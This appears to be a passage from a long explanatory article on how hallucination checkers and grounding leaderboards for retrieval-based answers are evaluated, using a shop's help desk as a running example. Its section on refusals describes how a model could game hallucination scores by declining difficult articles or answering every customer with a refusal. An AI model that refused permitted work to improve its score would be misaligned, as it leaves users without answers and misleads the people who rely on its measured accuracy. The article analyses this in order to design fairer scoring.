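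The method may also have lowered MiniCheck's ranking. It could find a wrong label only where one of four large general-purpose models had given a different verdict with a convincing reason, so every correction moved a label towards such a model's verdict. Every ambiguous example it removed was also one that such a model had been marked wrong on. Both changes favour systems whose verdicts resemble those of the four models. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking, but they included o1 and R1-Llama, which are closely related to models among the four. On the ambiguous examples, scored with their original labels, MiniCheck came first with 30.9%, while o1 scored 9.4%.

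The corrections by Seo and colleagues affected the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN most, reducing the number counted as unsupported in their sample from 47 to 21. GauntletScore's largest lead over its rivals was on the same dataset. If the labels in the full dataset are as unreliable as those in the sample, correcting them could erase much of that lead or increase it.

### Labels that miss errors

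Most of the corrections by Seo and colleagues changed "unsupported" to "supported" or removed a claim labelled unsupported. Other audits found the opposite problem, errors that annotators had missed. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had a model suggest possible errors in 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled free of errors. They checked the suggestions by hand and found real errors in 128 of the summaries. A second person labelled 150 of their examples and agreed with the first 88% of the time, but the researchers had already dropped 181 examples that they couldn't settle.

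RAGTruth has similar gaps. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares RAGTruth's labels with a revised set. The two differ on 1,546 answers, and the original annotators had found no hallucinations in 676 of those. In one, the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew."

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three model judges checked 176 RAGTruth answers that the original annotators had labelled clean. The judges flagged unsupported content in 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of them. The annotators probably missed some errors and the judges probably raised some false alarms, but these figures don't show how many of each. To learn how a checker performs on its own documents, an organisation needs its own labelled answers, preferably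 with two readers for each and a written rule for resolving their disagreements.

### Word overlap taken for support

A test can also have accurate labels but cover too narrow a range of skills. For *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 claims from LLM-AggreFact and kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label. By far the most common strategy was to match the claim to a passage that stated or contradicted it. Step-by-step checking, such as comparing each part of a recipe instruction with the source, appeared in at most about 0.9% of the explanations for any dataset. A high score on LLM-AggreFact therefore shows mainly that a checker can find the relevant text and match it to the claim. Excluding the fifth of claims that the model got wrong probably exaggerates this somewhat,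 because many of them are likely to need more than matching.

Rao and Callison-Burch then trained a small checker on the explanations and sorted its mistakes by type. The most common mistake on LLM-AggreFact, made on 5.3% of all claims, was accepting a claim because it shared words with the source. A larger model might have a different mix of errors.

Larger models do make mistakes of this kind. In one example from Seo and colleagues, a photographer crept up on a lion, which the news story calls "the hunter", until the click of his shutter alerted the animal to his presence. The claim used almost only words from the story, but said the click alerted the lion to the hunter's presence, which would mean the lion noticed itself. OpenAI's o3-mini accepted it. GPT-4o accepted a claim that a racing team's co-founder was his father's youngest son, although the source didn't give the order of birth.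 Missed details of this sort accounted for 47.1% of the 68 model errors that Seo and colleagues identified.

A shop's article might allow customers to return sale goods within 30 days if the goods are faulty. The claim "You can return sale goods within 30 days" repeats most of that rule but leaves out the condition.

### Evidence spread over several passages

The small checker trained by Rao and Callison-Burch failed to combine information from several sentences on 4.6% of LLM-AggreFact claims, almost as often as word overlap misled it. Datasets that require combining more information are harder. On the corrected examples from CoverBench, Seo and colleagues measured 59.3% for MiniCheck and 75.1% for o1 with worked examples. On Hover, the scores were 74.9% and 85.3%. Training data can close some of the gap between small checkers and o1. When Seo and colleagues added 25,200 artificial claims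 that required several documents to another small checker's training data, its score rose from 58.5% to 66.0% on CoverBench and from 75.6% to 81.0% on Hover.

A checker's verdict can also depend on how much text it is given around the best-matching sentence. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran six checkers on summaries of long documents. For court judgments, AlignScore's average support score was 0.36 when it was given only single retrieved sentences and 0.64 when it was also given two sentences on either side. MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60. These summaries had no human labels, so the higher scores don't prove that the verdicts were better.

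*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested checkers on 2,035 scientific and medical claims, each with five retrieved sentences. An entailment model that read one sentence at a time had a macro F1 of 31.6%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3 8B, a small general-purpose model that read all five together. Much of the difference came from the rule for combining the entailment model's five scores, which ignored the probability that a sentence was irrelevant ("neutral"). The entailment model wrongly gave a definite verdict on 978 claims that lacked evidence, although for 61.5% of them it had put more than 90% of its weighted probability on "neutral."

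### Over-caution with paraphrase

Qwen3 had the opposite fault. It found insufficient evidence for 289 of the 858 supported claims (33.7%), although it was right about 94% of the claims it did accept as supported. A few of these rejections may have occurred because the five retrieved sentences did not include the evidence. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues then tried accepting a definite verdict only when Qwen3 and the entailment model agreed. This corrected 11 of Qwen3's verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. Requiring agreement made the system worse because the entailment model was much weaker and every disagreement counted as insufficient evidence.

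Over-caution was also the most common error Rao and Callison-Burch found on SciFact, accounting for 41.4% of their small checker's mistakes. For example, the checker rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the source covered the substance of the claim but didn't mention the number of genomes.

To test how checkers handle paraphrase, Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite summaries without changing their meaning. A reliable checker should give both versions about the same score. AlignScore's scores for summaries of court judgments dropped sharply after paraphrasing, while MiniCheck's hardly changed. But MiniCheck had trouble when the rewrite expressed the same fact through a negation, for example "The shop does not refuse returns before day 31" in place of "The shop accepts returns until day 30." A program checked that the rewritten summaries kept their meaning, but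 no person confirmed it.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models to list the errors in a summary and told them to examine only what the summary contained. The two most common kinds of false alarm had nothing to do with wording. In one, the model flagged the summary for leaving something out. In the other, it failed to draw a simple inference from the source. A checker that makes the first mistake may wrongly flag an answer about refunds as unsupported because it omits the shop's opening hours.

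### Numbers and negation

Checking unit conversions and arithmetic requires more than matching text. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the source gives the boiling point of water as 212°F and the claim gives it as 100°C. MiniCheck rejected the claim. Rao and Callison-Burch's own small checker accepted it, though its written reasoning first treated 100°C as 100°F before giving the correct conversion. When they tested their checker on school mathematics problems, 43.2% of its errors were arithmetic errors.

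Other mistakes turn on a single word or digit. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, built 646 pairs of answers to medical questions. In each pair, one answer was correct and the other usually differed by one detail that GPT-4o had changed. They kept only changes that had misled a model judge, so these errors are harder than average. One checker with access to evidence caught them at these rates:

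| Change | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Higher mortality in patients "with" head injuries becomes "without" | 58.8% |
| Number | A threshold of 60 becomes 50 | 76.5% |
| Direction | A "higher" rate of transfusions becomes "lower" | 82.4% |

Changes of direction made up only 3% of the pairs, about 20 in all, so the last figure is imprecise. The low rate for negation is more troubling for a help desk, where the whole answer may be "can" or "cannot". Negating a sentence leaves its topic and important nouns unchanged, so a checker that relies on word overlap has almost no difference to detect.

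CodeCut's *Stop Treating Your RAG Grounding Score as a Safety Net* describes a small test of LettuceDetect, an open-source checker. LettuceDetect flagged 75 of 100 RAGTruth answers that contained unsupported text. When the tester reversed one statement in each of 100 clean answers, the count of flagged answers rose only from 13 to 17. Changing one number raised the count from 16 to 48. The shop could run the same test in an afternoon by changing "30 days" to "60 days" or "can" to "cannot" in approved answers and counting how many the checker catches.

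The medical results also depended on the passage. Macro F1 ranged from 68% to 91% with the right passage, but fell as low as about 35% with a deliberately wrong one. Giving every answer the same label would score 33.3%. An unrelated passage supports neither version of an answer, so rejecting both would be correct by the "according to" test, even though it scores badly here.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the checker decline to judge when the question and the passage share few words. On a mixture of right and wrong passages, this raised macro F1 on the remaining cases from 61.0% to 74.2%. But the wrong passages were easy to recognise, averaging 0.03 similarity to the question, against 0.37 for the right ones. The shop's outdated article about a 30-day refund period would match a question about refunds as closely as a correct article would.

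Three annotators with biomedical training also struggled with the medical errors. They saw both answers and a retrieved extract, and their majority verdict reached a macro F1 of 53.3%, close to guessing. Kwok and colleagues attribute the low score to extracts that lacked the deciding evidence. After checking the disputed pairs against the full sources, the researchers confirmed 85.8% of the altered answers as real errors. A reviewer who sees only the passage that a checker saw may therefore be unable to correct the checker's verdict.

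### True claims that the source does not contain

A language model used as a checker can wrongly mark a claim as supported by the source because the claim matches facts stored in the model. In one example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds that the asteroid was Ryugu, which is true but not in the source. The researchers sorted 150 missed errors from each of their four models, and true additions like this were the most common kind for every model. The best model scored only 0.67 on F1, the measure that macro F1 averages.

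To test whether knowledge was the cause, they took true additions that the model, GPT-4o, had missed and replaced them with false ones of the same type, such as another city in place of London. The model then caught 88.1% of them. It might have caught some of the original additions on a second attempt, but that is unlikely to explain so large an effect, since even in its best setting it found only a little over half of all errors.

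This failure matters less than the others for a customer's question, because the added claim is true. It is more serious when the organisation's rules differ from general knowledge. If most shops refund to the original card, a checker may accept "The money goes to your card" for a shop that gives only store credit and whose article doesn't mention payment. A test made only of deliberately false statements would miss this problem, so the shop should also test the checker with true statements that its articles don't contain.

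### How many flags are right

Tests such as LLM-AggreFact contain far more unsupported claims than a good help desk should produce. The base rate, the share of claims that are unsupported before checking, has a large effect on how useful a checker's flags are. GauntletScore's Reader A kept 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims from the shop, 5% of them unsupported:

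- of the 50 unsupported claims, it catches about 33 and misses about 17;
- of the 950 supported claims, it wrongly flags 10.9%, or about 104.

It raises 137 flags in total, and 33 of them are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore about 24%, or one in four. In general,

precision = u × c / (u × c + (1 − u) × f)

where u is the base rate, c is the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches and f is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. If c and f stay the same, precision falls quickly as mistakes become rarer.

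| Claims unsupported | Caught, per 1,000 claims | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22%, as in LLM-AggreFact | 147 | 73 | 85 | 63% |
| 10% | 67 | 33 | 98 | 40% |
| 5% | 33 | 17 | 104 | 24% |
| 2% | 13 | 7 | 107 | 11% |

The checker is still useful when 5% of claims are unsupported, because only about 1.9% of the claims it accepts are unsupported. But someone has to review the claims it flags. Seo and colleagues spent four minutes on each of their difficult examples, and at that pace 137 flags would take about nine hours. Checking flags against a short help article would take less time, but staff would still find nothing wrong with three out of four flagged claims.

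At any given base rate, the checker with the higher ratio of catch rate (c) to false-alarm rate (f) has the higher precision. Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but different ratios. On whole RAGTruth answers, Perplexity's Decider and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an unsupported claim, the Decider would catch 34 of them and raise about 30 false alarms, a precision of 53%. The stricter gpt-6-sol would catch 47 and raise about 274 false alarms, a precision of 15%. A shop with few staff would probably prefer the Decider, while one that gives advice on medicines might accept the extra review work to catch 13 more faulty answers.

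### Fabricated references at a 2% base rate

The same arithmetic applies to programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. An audit found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 such programs on real and fabricated bibliography entries. The task is to check whether a cited work exists and whether its title, authors and other details are correct, but not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it.

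The programs wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references. If 2% of references were fabricated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, the best would find one fabricated reference in every six to ten flags, and the worst would find fewer than one in 35. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of genuine ones. At those rates, 87% of its flags are correct on the main test set, where 54% of the references are fabricated, but only 11% would be correct if 2% were fabricated.

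Letting GPT-5.1 run up to five database searches per reference raised the share of fabrications it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised the share of genuine references it wrongly flagged from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, although each database covers only part of the literature. Kim and colleagues advise flagging a reference only when all the databases lack it or when its details conflict with a record, and sending uncertain cases to a person.

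Kim and colleagues also built a two-stage system that follows this approach. A rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a model. The system caught 99.0% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine references. If 2% of references were fabricated, about one flag in three would be correct. They treat these results as an upper limit because they developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

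The ranking of the programs also depends on how "fabricated" is defined. A reference that gives the wrong conference for a real paper is inaccurate, but people disagree about whether it is fabricated, and how such cases are counted changes which program ranks first. Because flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author, Kim and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag.

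## FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard: models grading models

Besides a checker, the shop needs a model to write its answers. Two public leaderboards compare models by how closely they keep to a source. In Google's FACTS Grounding, models answer requests about documents, and other large models grade the answers. Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG, has models summarise articles and grades the summaries with a classifier trained for that purpose. In both cases, the grader's errors affect the scores.

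### How FACTS Grounding works

Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test with 1,719 examples. Each one combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that the document can answer, and an instruction to use only that document. In one example, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the writers of the examples avoided requests that call for expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning.

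Model judges check whether an answer addresses the request and whether the supplied text supports every claim that needs support. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks, so a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

Each judge scores a model by the share of its answers that the judge accepts, and the leaderboard averages these scores. It uses several judges because language models tend to grade their own output generously. Version 1 used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Version 2, released in December 2025, kept the documents and requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed their instructions.

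Averaging the judges' scores reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. If both current judges favoured their own developer's models, Google and OpenAI would each get half the benefit and Anthropic would get none. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias by having three models judge their own and one another's answers, and found little sign of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 31 of its own answers faulty and 29 of those from OpenAI's o3-mini, while o3-mini judged 64 of its own faulty and 52 of Gemini's.

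The judges differed greatly in strictness, although they ranked the models almost identically. Of the same 511 answers from o3-mini, Gemini marked 29 (6%) as faulty, o3-mini marked 64 (13%) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick marked 94 (18%).

### The FACTS judges compared with people

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had already rated, 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they published.

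| Judge | Used in | Grounded answers accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 249 | 10 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 223 | 20 | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 198 | 19 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 210 | 33 | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 183 | 46 | 64.1% |

The new judges are much better at catching ungrounded answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still misses half of them. They also reject more grounded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human raters on 75.9% of the answers and GPT-5 on 71.6%, whereas a program that accepted every answer would have agreed on 78.8%. Cheng and colleagues chose the two judges by macro F1, on which such a program would score poorly.

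The change of judges also shifted the scores. Human ratings gave this set of answers an average of 78.8%. The version 1 judges would have given it 85.9%, about seven points too high, and the version 2 judges 70.3%, about eight points too low. This probably explains most of the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of that model from June 2025, before the judges changed, and Cheng and colleagues report 74.2% under version 2. A buyer who compared the two scores could wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

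In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Most of these figures have a margin of about plus or minus two points, so the three models behind the leader are effectively tied. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built the benchmark its own model was leading. By March 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first on the grounding test with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

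The best model's score of 76% may be close to the highest possible. On the 320 test answers, the two current judges accepted an average of 78% of the answers that people had rated as grounded. If they are equally strict on the leaderboard, a model that never made a mistake would score about 78%. Their error rates may well differ there, because they depend on the kind of answers being judged. Still, a score of 76% does not mean that the best model misstates its source in a quarter of its answers.

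### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a summary that uses only the article, draws no inferences and is at most a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores the summary against the article from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5, however far below, counts as a hallucination, and the model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that do.

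The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. By 2025 the leading models all had similarly high scores, so late that year Vectara introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 articles. They run up to 32,000 tokens and cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are simple texts like news features, and the rest are complex ones like a signal processor manual. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

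Hallucination rates rose on the new set, as Vectara had intended, and were higher for longer and more complex articles. More surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and did not make Vectara's list of the 25 best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

### Why newer models can score worse

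Chance is unlikely to explain the order. With 7,700 articles, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. Differences in article difficulty can't explain it either, because every model summarises the same articles.

Summary length could explain much of the difference in hallucination rates between models. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 15 claims has a 14.0% chance. Two models with the same error rate per claim could end up as far apart as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Pro if one writes three times as much. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but does not adjust the hallucination rate for it. The shop could compare models more fairly by counting errors per claim, though a customer who gets a longer answer is still more likely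 to see at least one error.

Vectara noticed that many of the models with high rates are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other tests don't consistently show reasoning models doing worse. On FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36.2%, below the 45.6% of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. But two other reasoning models did better than both. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score. To isolate the effect, someone would have to run the same model with reasoning on and off and compare summaries of similar length.

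The classifier's own errors are a third possibility. When a classifier catches a share c of faulty summaries and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, a model whose true rate is u gets a measured rate of

measured rate = u × c + (1 − u) × f

HHEM flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries. As long as it flags faulty summaries at least as often as sound ones, f, the share of that model's sound summaries it wrongly flags, is at most 3.3%. If f were the same for every model, false alarms would account for no more than about 3 percentage points of Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% rate.

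However, HHEM may not be equally accurate for every model. Some checkers reject accurate paraphrases, so a model that rewords its source freely could get more false alarms than one that copies phrases. Tamber and colleagues note that a program that only copied parts of the article would avoid hallucinations altogether. To measure any difference in false alarms, people would have to label a sample of summaries from both the high-scoring and the low-scoring models.

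FACTS Grounding offers a partial check, since it uses different judges and a different task. Newer models did not always do better there either. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.1 by 7 points. HHEM's errors are therefore unlikely to fully explain the similar pattern on Vectara's leaderboard. Some of the declines on FACTS Grounding could come from answers that did not address the request, because the published score counts these as failures along with ungrounded answers.

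The cheaper or older model may suit the shop better for answers that stay close to an article. The shop would need to compare the models on its own articles, because neither leaderboard tests short answers to customers' questions.

### FaithBench: summaries chosen to be difficult

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Vectara and several universities, tested how well HHEM and competing detectors handled difficult cases. The researchers started from the leaderboard's summaries and looked for articles where five popular detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, disagreed most often. The final collection has 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 articles, written by ten models from eight families.

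Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful passages. They called an addition "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or was both unsupported and untrue. A "benign" addition was absent from the article, but a reader would accept it as true or reasonable. An addition was "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination. In some batches, the annotators' agreement was no better than chance before they discussed their differences. It rose considerably afterward.

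The detectors did little better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%. In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara had presented that version of its classifier as better than GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations, and it did score higher on FaithBench, with 55.7% to GPT-4's 53.5%.

The researchers picked cases on which detectors disagreed, so these figures don't measure how the detectors perform on ordinary summaries. Whenever two detectors disagree, one of them is wrong, which puts the detectors used for the selection at a particular disadvantage. MiniCheck wasn't used for the selection, but its best version still scored only 55.0%.

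Vectara's ranking of the ten models nevertheless broadly matched the human one. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B ranked first, second and third both on Vectara's leaderboard and in the human count of unwanted hallucinations. A detector that fails on hard cases can still rank models reasonably well, because the leaderboard also includes many easy cases. Those easy cases can't make up for a mistake when a checker has to approve or block one particular answer.

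### FaithJudge: showing the judge other annotated answers

Tamber and colleagues then used the human annotations to guide a model acting as judge. When their system, FaithJudge, assesses a FaithBench summary, its prompt includes the nine other summaries of the same article, with annotators' notes showing which words are hallucinated, how serious each error is and which part of the article bears on it. The judge can then detect a mistake that another model has already made, and it has examples of what people accepted as a fair paraphrase and what they marked as an error.

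For the shop, an employee would collect several answers about refunds and mark the errors in each. One answer might extend the 30-day period to sale goods, and another might start the period at the order date instead of the delivery date. The judge would receive these marked answers and the refund article each time it checked a new answer about refunds.

With annotated examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, up from 68.8% with the best prompt without examples. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and accepted 176 of 203 consistent ones. These figures exclude the benign and questionable cases. When Tamber and colleagues counted those cases as errors, on the slightly smaller set of summaries used for their leaderboard, the score was 77.6%. The table compares o3-mini with and without annotated examples on that set and on three kinds of RAGTruth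 answers.

| Task | Balanced accuracy without examples | With annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth descriptions of businesses, written from data | 75.1% | 85.1% |

The gain is smallest, at 3.8 points, on question answering, the task closest to a help desk's. It might still be worth having for a few articles that produce most of the shop's traffic. The method doesn't help with articles nobody has annotated. The examples also go out of date when the article changes. If the shop cuts the return period from 30 days to 14, an old answer marked correct under the 30-day policy would mislead the judge.

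FaithJudge ranked ten models more like human annotators did than Vectara's HHEM leaderboard did. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human annotations, compared with 16 for HHEM. This comparison counted benign and questionable additions as hallucinations, which partly explains why HHEM's ranking looks worse here than it did in the 2024 study. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from FaithJudge's leaderboard of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.9% for GPT-4o.

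### What happens when a model refuses

A score that only counted unsupported claims would rate a model as perfect if it answered every customer with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The reply contains no claim about returns, so no article can contradict it. A vague answer has the same advantage. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and learns only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

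FACTS Grounding counts both kinds of reply as inaccurate, so a model that refused everything would score zero. The FaithJudge leaderboard counts a reply that fails to do the task as a hallucination, so the same model would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Both rules remove the incentive to refuse, but they also combine two failures in one number. The shop would want to know whether a model with a poor score invents things or is evasive.

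Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only from the articles a model summarised, and separately publishes the answer rate, which is the share of articles summarised. A model that refused every article would have an answer rate of zero and no hallucination rate. Vectara's published charts of the leading models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

Even with that cut-off, a model can lower its hallucination rate somewhat by refusing difficult articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 5% of 900 ordinary articles and in half of 100 difficult ones. If it summarises all of them, 95 of its 1,000 summaries are faulty, a rate of 9.5%. If it refuses 50 of the difficult articles, its answer rate is 95%, and 70 of its 950 summaries are faulty, a rate of 7.4%.

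Refusing is sometimes the right response, but these scores give no credit for it. Every FACTS request can be answered from its document, so a refusal is always a failure. Vectara's instructions allow a model to decline when an article is unreadable or has too little content, but the answer rate doesn't separate justified refusals from unjustified ones. If a customer asks whether the shop ships to Norway and no article mentions shipping abroad, the model should say that it doesn't know or pass the question to staff. Before choosing a model, the shop could mix such questions with ones its articles answer, and count how often each model declines in each group.

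## VeriTrail: checking text produced in several steps

The checks so far assume that a model writes its answer directly from the source, but longer jobs often take several steps. Suppose the shop sells a coffee machine with a ten-chapter manual and wants a one-page guide for its help pages. A model summarises each chapter and then summarises the summaries. According to chapter 7, owners should descale the machine every 30 days and never use vinegar. The model wrongly recommends vinegar in its summary of that chapter and repeats the advice in the guide. A checker that compares the guide with the chapter summaries will miss the mistake, because one of them supports it.

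Comparing the guide with the whole manual could catch the error, but it wouldn't show which step introduced it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method that does both. The paper is from Microsoft Research and appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### How VeriTrail traces a claim

VeriTrail starts from the finished text and works back towards the sources.

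1. It represents the whole process as a graph. Every piece of text is a node, and an arrow runs from each text to any text that the model wrote from it. The coffee machine guide has 21 nodes: ten chapters, ten summaries and the guide.
2. Claimify, the claim splitter described earlier, extracts claims from the final text. VeriTrail also breaks each claim into smaller parts, which help it find evidence but don't get verdicts of their own.
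3. A model reads the texts that fed directly into the final one. It returns the ID numbers of sentences that strongly suggest the claim, or any part of it, is true or false, and it summarises them. The program discards any ID that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation. It could still summarise a real one badly.
4. A model gives an interim verdict: fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
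5. VeriTrail moves one step back. If the verdict was "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. If the verdict was "not fully supported", it goes back from every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
6. When it reaches the original sources and has evidence from them, the latest verdict is final. It stops early and rejects the claim after *q* "not fully supported" verdicts in a row, where the user chooses *q*, or when it runs out of texts to check.

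In the first round, VeriTrail rates the vinegar claim "fully supported" because of the faulty summary. In the second round, it checks chapter 7 and finds the warning against vinegar, so the claim fails. VeriTrail then finds the last round in which the claim passed and names the step that produced the evidence for that round, which here is the step that summarised the chapters.

A claim can pass only when VeriTrail has reached an original source, but it can fail before then. Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a shorter account for general readers, gives an example of each. VeriTrail traces the first claim, that US legislators have tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies, through four rounds to a news quotation about a North Carolina bill to cap the price of insulin. A reader can then decide whether one state's bill justifies the broader wording. The second claim, that problems with repairing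 electric car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China, fails in two consecutive rounds. Because *q* is set to 2, VeriTrail stops there without opening any news articles and attributes the error to the final answer.

### Results on books and news

Metropolitansky and Larson built two test collections that include every intermediate text. The first has summaries of 22 books that average 118,000 tokens. A model summarised sections of each book and then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries. The second has answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles, written by a system called GraphRAG. GraphRAG uses a model to extract entities, such as people and organisations, from each passage and describe how they are related. The model then writes reports on groups of related entities and answers the questions from those reports. This produced about 114,000 pieces of text per question,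 all but 3,199 of them model-written or derived from model-written text.

Of the 734 claims from the books, 14% were unsupported, as were 26% of the 560 claims from the news answers. The table compares VeriTrail with other checkers. VeriTrail and the checker that judged similar passages both used GPT-4o.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, books | News | Unsupported claims caught, books | News | Cost per claim, books | News |
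|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 84.6% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 89.8% | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 70.8% | 55.9% | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| Judging the 15 source passages most similar to the claim | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.8% | 57.5% | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 69.0% | 69.4% | 60.4% | 43.3% | – | – |
| AlignScore | 67.5% | 62.7% | 61.5% | 55.1% | – | – |
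| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading the whole source | 60.8% | 57.6% | 31.2% | 70.1% | $0.38 | $3.37 |
| INFUSE, an entailment checker | 59.5% | 50.1% | 82.3% | 100.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading all or most of the source | 58.2% | 61.5% | 17.7% | 29.1% | $0.06 | $0.54 |

With *q* at 1, only 44% of VeriTrail's flags on the books and 55% of its flags on the news were right. Raising *q* to 3 increased those figures to 76% and 85%, but VeriTrail then missed 44% of the unsupported news claims, probably because the extra rounds gave the model more chances to accept them.

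For the smaller checkers and the one that judged similar passages, Metropolitansky and Larson reported the settings that worked best on the test itself, which favours those methods over VeriTrail. But the labels for the news claims are uncertain. Agreement among the five annotators was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one of the paper's two authors decided the label for 19% of the claims. The models that read whole sources date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may come closer to VeriTrail's results.

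To find out what produced the gain, the researchers tested a version that kept the tracing but picked evidence by similarity instead of having a model select sentences. They ran it on about a third of the claims. On the news, tracing raised balanced accuracy from 70.2% to 82.8%, and model-selected evidence raised it further to 85.8%. On the books, tracing raised balanced accuracy from 72.7% to 75.4% but lowered macro F1 from 66.6% to 61.5%. Most of the improvement on the books came from having a model select the evidence.

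Human annotation cost $1.65 per claim for the books and $2.41 for the news, and VeriTrail with GPT-4o saved less than half of that at *q* = 1. The news answers averaged 28 claims, so checking one with GPT-4o cost about $34. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, VeriTrail cost $0.14 per news claim, or about $4 per answer, and still beat the other methods. The shop could justify $4 for a guide that it checks once before publication, but hardly for every reply to a customer. Microsoft uses VeriTrail only for research and doesn't sell it.

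### Where the errors came in

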